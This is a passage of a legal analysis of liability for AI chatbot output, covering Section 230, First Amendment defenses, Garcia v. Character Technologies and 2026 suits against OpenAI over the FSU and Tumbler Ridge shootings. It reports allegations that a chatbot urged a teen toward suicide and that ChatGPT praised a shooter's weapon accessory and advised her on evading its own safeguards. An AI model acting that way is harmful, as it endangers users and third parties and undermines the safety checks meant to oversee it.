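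The difference matters when a user asks a chatbot for instructions, such as how to build a bomb. If the chatbot displays a passage from a website and links to it, the company has nearly the same defense as a search engine. If the chatbot combines several pages into a summary, the company can still argue that the dangerous information came from the original authors. But if the chatbot fills gaps in the instructions and adapts them to a building the user has named, its additions are much of what makes the answer useful for the crime. Miers's argument is weakest in that last case, because neither the user nor any website supplied those additions.

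### Bouck v. Meta

In March 2026, a federal court in California applied the test to AI-generated text in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors said that scammers had used ads on Facebook and Instagram to draw them into buying Chinese penny stocks, which the scammers then sold at inflated prices. The scammers had allegedly used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new wording, images and videos from an advertiser's message. Judge Richard Seeborg acknowledged that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers," but wrote that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta" (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). He therefore refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

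On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent ads. He reasoned that the scammers alone had created the unlawful content and that Meta had supplied neutral tools for distributing it.

Excerpts from *Bouck* in The Volokh Conspiracy show that Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which another judge let a businessman sue over ads that falsely showed him endorsing cryptocurrency. But Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call Seeborg's treatment of Meta as the creator unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit. They point out that he could have reached the same result by finding only that Meta had plausibly made a material contribution.

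The opinion also bears on whether a company knows about content that only its software has reviewed. Meta said that an automated system had reviewed the ads. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software for the first check and could not plead ignorance on that basis. If other courts agreed, a victim could argue that an AI company knew about a murder plan because its filter had scanned the conversation. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that Seeborg never explained whether the automated review counted as knowledge on Meta's part or whether Meta was willfully blind.

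*Bouck* is weak authority because it is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. Seeborg dismissed the case on another ground in June 2026. The plaintiffs had argued, to defeat Section 230, that Meta had written false statements that led people to buy shares. Seeborg ruled that, if so, a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims. A second judge applied the same reasoning to two similar suits in July.

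### Why the two defenses conflict

The argument that defeated the Section 230 defense in *Bouck* also helped end the case, and AI companies face a similar difficulty. A company that claims creators' rights under the First Amendment must say that its choices make the model's answer its own expression, which conflicts with the claim it needs for Section 230, that the answer is information from someone else.

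A federal appeals court has already used the argument that platforms' recommendations are their own speech to reject a Section 230 defense. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking challenge to her. The Supreme Court had recently treated the way platforms compile and arrange posts as the platforms' own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, Section 230 did not protect them. Seeborg's decision in *Suddeth* shows that courts in the Ninth Circuit still treat recommendations differently. But a chatbot company has a weaker Section 230 defense than either defendant, because its model composes the words as well as selecting them.

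Calling the answer the user's speech would fit both defenses better, because the company would be supplying a tool and the information would come from the user. That is believable when someone asks a chatbot to polish a letter he has drafted, but not when he asks for a method of killing that he does not know. The company can avoid the conflict by asserting listeners' rights, which it can do without saying who the speaker is.

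Companies have other reasons not to claim authorship. Atkinson and colleagues found no large developer that describes its model's output as the company's own speech, and Google tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views. FIRE, arguing for First Amendment protection, wrote that developers train a model to construct "the outputs that the developer intends." A company sued over a murder plan would not want a jury to hear that statement, because it suggests the company intended the chatbot's answer.

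### What the judge decided in Garcia

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major American case about a death and a chatbot, the company behind the app Character.AI relied on listeners' rights. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the leading decision in May 2025. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, which ask a court to end a case at the start, so she had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

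Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character Technologies' chatbot app in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones* and came to believe he was in love with one of them. In February 2024 he told it that he could come home right away, and it urged him to. He died by suicide moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on similar models. Her claims included negligence, strict product liability, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

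The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young male customers, and to a lecturer who had defended unmarried people's access to contraceptives.

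The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway found that the defendants had not explained how they were alike. She also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage." Courthouse News reported that she had said the company's models were not speech, but her order did not go that far.

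Conway let Garcia bring product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged design defects, meaning features or omissions that made the app unreasonably dangerous, included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

Conway rejected only one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at Garcia. She let the negligence claim continue under a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce that risk. She also allowed the founders to renew their objection to being sued in Florida after more fact-finding.

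Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. Conway held that this claim required actual knowledge, and that negligence or recklessness was not enough. But she found that internal Google research on the dangers of its earlier model was enough to suggest that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had allegedly adapted its computing services to this one customer. Google did not need to know about Setzer, because the wrong it had allegedly assisted was releasing the product. By that reasoning, a model's maker accused of assisting a murder would need to have known about the murder.

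Section 230 does not appear in the order, and none of the defenses Conway describes depends on it. *Garcia* therefore gives no guidance on whether the statute protects chatbots.

### Criticism and defense of the order

Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, answers that speech means stringing words together, and that Conway should have asked who was speaking. He partly blames the defendants' strategy of relying on listeners' rights, which let them avoid calling themselves publishers but gave up some of their strongest arguments. The listener whose rights they invoked was a boy who had allegedly become addicted to the chatbot's output.

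FIRE points out that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment analysis "might" be different for AI. It adds that a model's output could not be defamatory if it were not speech, yet several people have sued AI companies for defamation. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argue that people express themselves throughout a chatbot's development, from choosing training data to writing rules such as OpenAI's instruction that its model should not give detailed steps for illicit activities. They also defend the user's right to receive answers. But they take no position on who should win, and say that protecting chatbot output would not rule out all liability.

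Conway's ruling is best defended as narrower than her critics feared. She had no binding precedent, the defendants had relied on analogies without developing them, and they could have raised the issue again once there was evidence. Garcia's lawyers, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), described the central issue as whether the model was a defective product. A company can add age checks without changing what its characters say to adults, so at least part of the case did not require her to decide whether the output was speech.

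The defense is less convincing for the rest of the case. Conway reasoned that Setzer's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but a plaintiff could say the same of almost any harmful answer. Goldman thinks there is no real line between an app's defects and its content, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. That seems right for a character's manner of speaking, but not for age checks or reporting tools.

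### The settlement

FIRE, CDT and EFF had filed their briefs to support an immediate appeal, but Conway refused to allow one in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court disagreed with her.

In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits (Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026)). The court dismissed *Garcia*, giving the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The settlement ended the case without an appellate ruling, so Conway's order binds no other court.

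*Garcia* was about a user's suicide and the design of a companion app, and nobody alleged that a chatbot had given instructions for a crime against someone else. In a case about such instructions, the answer's content would be the main cause of harm, and Conway did not allow product-liability claims based on content. Her negligence ruling may help victims' families more, because the Florida rule she applied covers foreseeable risks to other people as well as to the user. The families would still have to show that the company could have controlled the risk, and a court would eventually have to answer the First Amendment question she postponed.

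## Lawsuits over shootings in which the attacker had used ChatGPT (2026)

Other judges may soon have to answer the First Amendment question that Conway postponed in *Garcia*. Victims of two shootings, one at Florida State University in April 2025 and the other in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The suits concern conversations that the attackers allegedly had with the chatbot beforehand. They are closer to *Rice* than *Garcia* was, because the victims were people other than the user. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida attacker was planning. It had closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting.

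### The Florida State University suits

Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, then 20, of killing two people and wounding six on Florida State University's Tallahassee campus. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the attack by answering questions about guns, busy hours on campus and the publicity that shootings receive. In August a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

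Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) lists Joshi's claims as negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Battery normally requires an intent to cause harmful contact, so it raises the same difficulty as aiding and abetting. The other claims do not require proof that OpenAI meant to help a killer. Joshi has said that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. Such general knowledge, if proved, may support a negligence claim but would probably not make the company an accomplice.

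OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. How much this helps OpenAI depends on the claim. The availability of the same information elsewhere does not by itself defeat a claim of aiding a crime, just as a getaway driver is still an accomplice if the killer could have taken a taxi. In a negligence case, however, Joshi must show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to what happened, which will be difficult if Ikner could have found the same facts in a few minutes with a search engine.

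OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues, among other things, that it could not have known what the shooter planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has told the court the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. *Garcia* helps her more with negligence and claims about ChatGPT's design than with any product-liability claim about the content of its answers.

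### Would a person have been charged with murder?

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced subpoenas to OpenAI over the shooting (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*) and opened a criminal investigation. He said that a person who had given Ikner the same answers would face a murder charge.

Florida law treats someone who helps with a murder as though he had committed it, but only if he intended the crime to take place. Uthmeier's remark is therefore correct about a person who knew the plan and wanted it to succeed, but wrong about one who answered the same questions without suspecting anything. Reason treats ChatGPT like the second person, describing its answers as neutral information in response to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent."

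Each of these questions may be innocent on its own. Hunters ask about guns, students ask when a building is crowded, and journalists and criminologists study how the media cover shootings. Someone who heard all three from the same stranger would have more reason to worry, especially if they came close together. The dispute is therefore about the whole conversation, including anything Ikner wrote about himself, rather than whether each answer was factual.

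Even a worrying conversation would not prove murder, because prosecutors would have to prove that someone at OpenAI had intent, and suspicion alone does not establish it. The comparison with a human helper works better as an argument about negligence. If a reasonable person would have stopped answering, a jury might ask why the company had not built a model that would stop too.

In June, Uthmeier's office also brought a civil case, making Florida the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, while failing to warn users of its dangers. Because these consumer-protection claims concern what OpenAI told the public about its product, Florida could win them without showing that the company had assisted any particular crime.

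### Tumbler Ridge: the account that OpenAI closed

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning," according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The company banned the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

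These facts are not seriously disputed, but the two sides disagree about what happened inside OpenAI between the flag and the decision not to call the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, found a credible threat of gun violence against real people, and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company overruled them.

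Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on April 29. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that their claims include negligence and product liability. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the families also accuse the defendants of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints on September 2. The government of British Columbia is also suing.

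The September complaints add an allegation about motive, that the decision not to call the police came from the team responsible for public relations and political relationships, led by Chris Lehane, and that Altman ratified it. One teacher's complaint alleges this "on information and belief," which means that her lawyers believe it but cannot yet prove it from direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and that the investigators report to Kwon himself. He also denied that public relations had played any part. His quoted remarks do not address whether the investigators had recommended calling the police, which matters more to the negligence claim than who rejected the advice.

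The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarizes magazine articles from the fall, which reported that in the later conversations ChatGPT had praised a weapon accessory Van Rootselaar had made and had advised her on getting around its own safeguards. Scholars had expected AI companies to benefit from the defense that a user who tricks a model is to blame for what it then produces. That defense is weaker for OpenAI if ChatGPT itself told Van Rootselaar how to trick it.

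### Where the Canadian victims should sue

In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company argues that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It told the court that the case involves the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The list also suggests that OpenAI may later argue that other institutions had their own chances to prevent the attack.

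If the cases moved to Canada, a court applying Canadian law would have no reason to apply the First Amendment, so OpenAI would lose a defense and *Rice* would be mostly irrelevant. The company may still prefer Canada, because courts there cap damages for pain and suffering and award punitive damages sparingly. A British Columbia statute also prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, which would limit how the victims could use Altman's letter.

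If the cases stay in California, the First Amendment will probably become central. On the day the families sued, Miller (2026) wrote in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that the suits could let courts decide definitively whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to some of the families' claims than to others. They can argue that OpenAI should have called the police without asking a court to punish anything ChatGPT wrote. But their aiding-and-abetting claim almost has to rely on the chatbot's answers, because merely failing to stop a crime does not usually count as assisting it.

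### The therapist's duty to warn

The claim about silence has its own problem because American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A graduate student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist told the campus police, who held the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her.

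The California Supreme Court ruled that her parents could sue. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else.

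The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI was in a similar position in June 2025 because it had a user's private statements, which trained staff had judged to be a credible threat. A telephone call would have taken little effort. The company also says publicly that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk" to others, so it can't easily argue that reporting is impractical.

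A therapist, however, meets a patient in person, often many times, and has professional standards for judging how dangerous the patient is. OpenAI's reviewers see only text from people they have never met, who may be drafting a thriller or venting after a bad day. Mistaken reports would send police to the homes of harmless people, and users who feared this might stop confiding in a chatbot even when it would help them. Kwon said his teams try to identify signs of violence while protecting users' privacy.

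A court could reduce the number of mistaken reports by imposing the duty only after a company's own reviewers had found a credible threat. But then a company could escape the duty by employing fewer reviewers. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the answer is regulation by an independent authority, because the people who now look at safety systems also profit from them. Legislation could require companies to look for threats as well as report them, which a court deciding a single lawsuit cannot easily do.

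*Tarasoff* also has limits that matter for mass shootings. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighborhood without saying which one, and he killed a boy after the county released him. The same court found that the county had no duty to warn. A threat to shoot people in general looks more like *Thompson* than *Tarasoff*, unless the flagged conversations pointed to a particular school or person. *Tarasoff* is a better fit for the case of a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe. She says that the company had once deactivated her stalker's account over mass-casualty weapons, knew he was dangerous, and failed to warn anyone named in his chat logs.

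Joshi has a harder case on this point than either. She sued in Florida, where an appeals court declined in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) to impose a duty to warn even on psychiatrists. OpenAI also says it could not have known about Ikner's plan, whereas its own systems had flagged Van Rootselaar.

Finally, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs must prove that a warning would have prevented the shooting. The campus police in *Tarasoff* were warned about the killer before the murder but released him. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and a jury would have to decide what the RCMP would probably have done in that time if warned.

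### The two shootings compared with Rice

| | *Rice v. Paladin* | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's aim | Paladin conceded, for one motion, that it meant to help murderers | OpenAI denies any wrongdoing | OpenAI prohibits violent use and banned the account |
| Lawful uses of the product | A jury could find that it had none | Very many | Very many |
| Who composed the text | A human author | A model | A model |
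| Knowledge about the attacker | None | None, according to OpenAI | Flagged eight months earlier; allegedly judged a credible threat |
| Content | A detailed manual covering every stage of the crime | Allegedly, answers about guns, busy hours and publicity | Allegedly, help with weapons and with evading safeguards |
| Link to the crime | The killer followed the book, and Paladin conceded that it had assisted him | Disputed | Not yet established |

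OpenAI compares well with Paladin in almost every respect except its knowledge of the Tumbler Ridge attacker. In the 2023 scholarship, even the raters who approved answers to criminal requests knew nothing about any particular killer. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's investigators had reviewed one person's conversations and believed that she was dangerous.

Knowing of a credible threat of gun violence comes close to specific knowledge but may not reach it, because such a threat is less definite than a plan to attack a particular school. Timing is also a problem, because an accomplice has to know about the crime while giving the help. OpenAI may have learned of the danger only after ChatGPT had answered the flagged messages, and it then closed the account. Later answers went to a new account that the company says it didn't know about. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger when ChatGPT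 gave those answers, the plaintiffs would need evidence that someone at the company had recognized the new account or had deliberately avoided checking whether a banned user had returned.

Even full knowledge might not be enough without purpose, and the ban is good evidence against purpose. Paladin advertised to criminals and sold to anyone who ordered, while OpenAI banned this customer. The plaintiffs can reply that the ban was easy to evade and that a company worried about public safety would also have called the police, but that shows carelessness rather than purpose. Proving everything they allege about Lehane would show that OpenAI put its reputation ahead of strangers' lives, which a jury might punish severely in a negligence case, but it would not show that anyone there wanted the shooting to happen.

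Luttig thought a jury could use the encouragement in *Hit Man* as evidence of what Paladin wanted. ChatGPT's reported praise for the weapon accessory is weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted, because Paladin had read its book and chosen to publish those words, whereas a chatbot may flatter a user about almost anything she has made. A jury could more reasonably take the praise as a sign that the product was badly designed, which would support the product-liability claims.

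### What the courts have decided

As of December 5, 2026, no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's motions to dismiss *Joshi* or the Tumbler Ridge suits, or decided whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would make the company liable. The rulings that have drawn attention are procedural.

In April, Judge Seeborg, who had decided *Bouck* the month before, refused to pause a suit by the estate of a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and OpenAI objected that the suit largely repeated an earlier state-court case by his mother's estate (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). Seeborg found important differences between the two. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his reasoning that a failure-to-warn claim depends on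 the specific risks a company knew about, and that the risk of users harming others may differ from the risk of their harming themselves. Seeborg decided only that both cases could proceed at once, but this distinction could matter later to victims of shootings, who would need evidence about the risk of users harming others.

In September, a federal judge sent Florida's civil suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge did not rule on the merits of the state's claims.

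The most recent order came on December 3 in the Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI and Altman wanted to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT. She ordered that most of the logs be released on December 8, except the conversations about explosives and other weapons, which the plaintiffs had asked to withhold.

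A user had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental-health problems, and Corley described its responses to her as "a central issue in these cases." Corley was explaining why the public should be able to read the logs, and she made no finding that the responses had contributed to the shooting.
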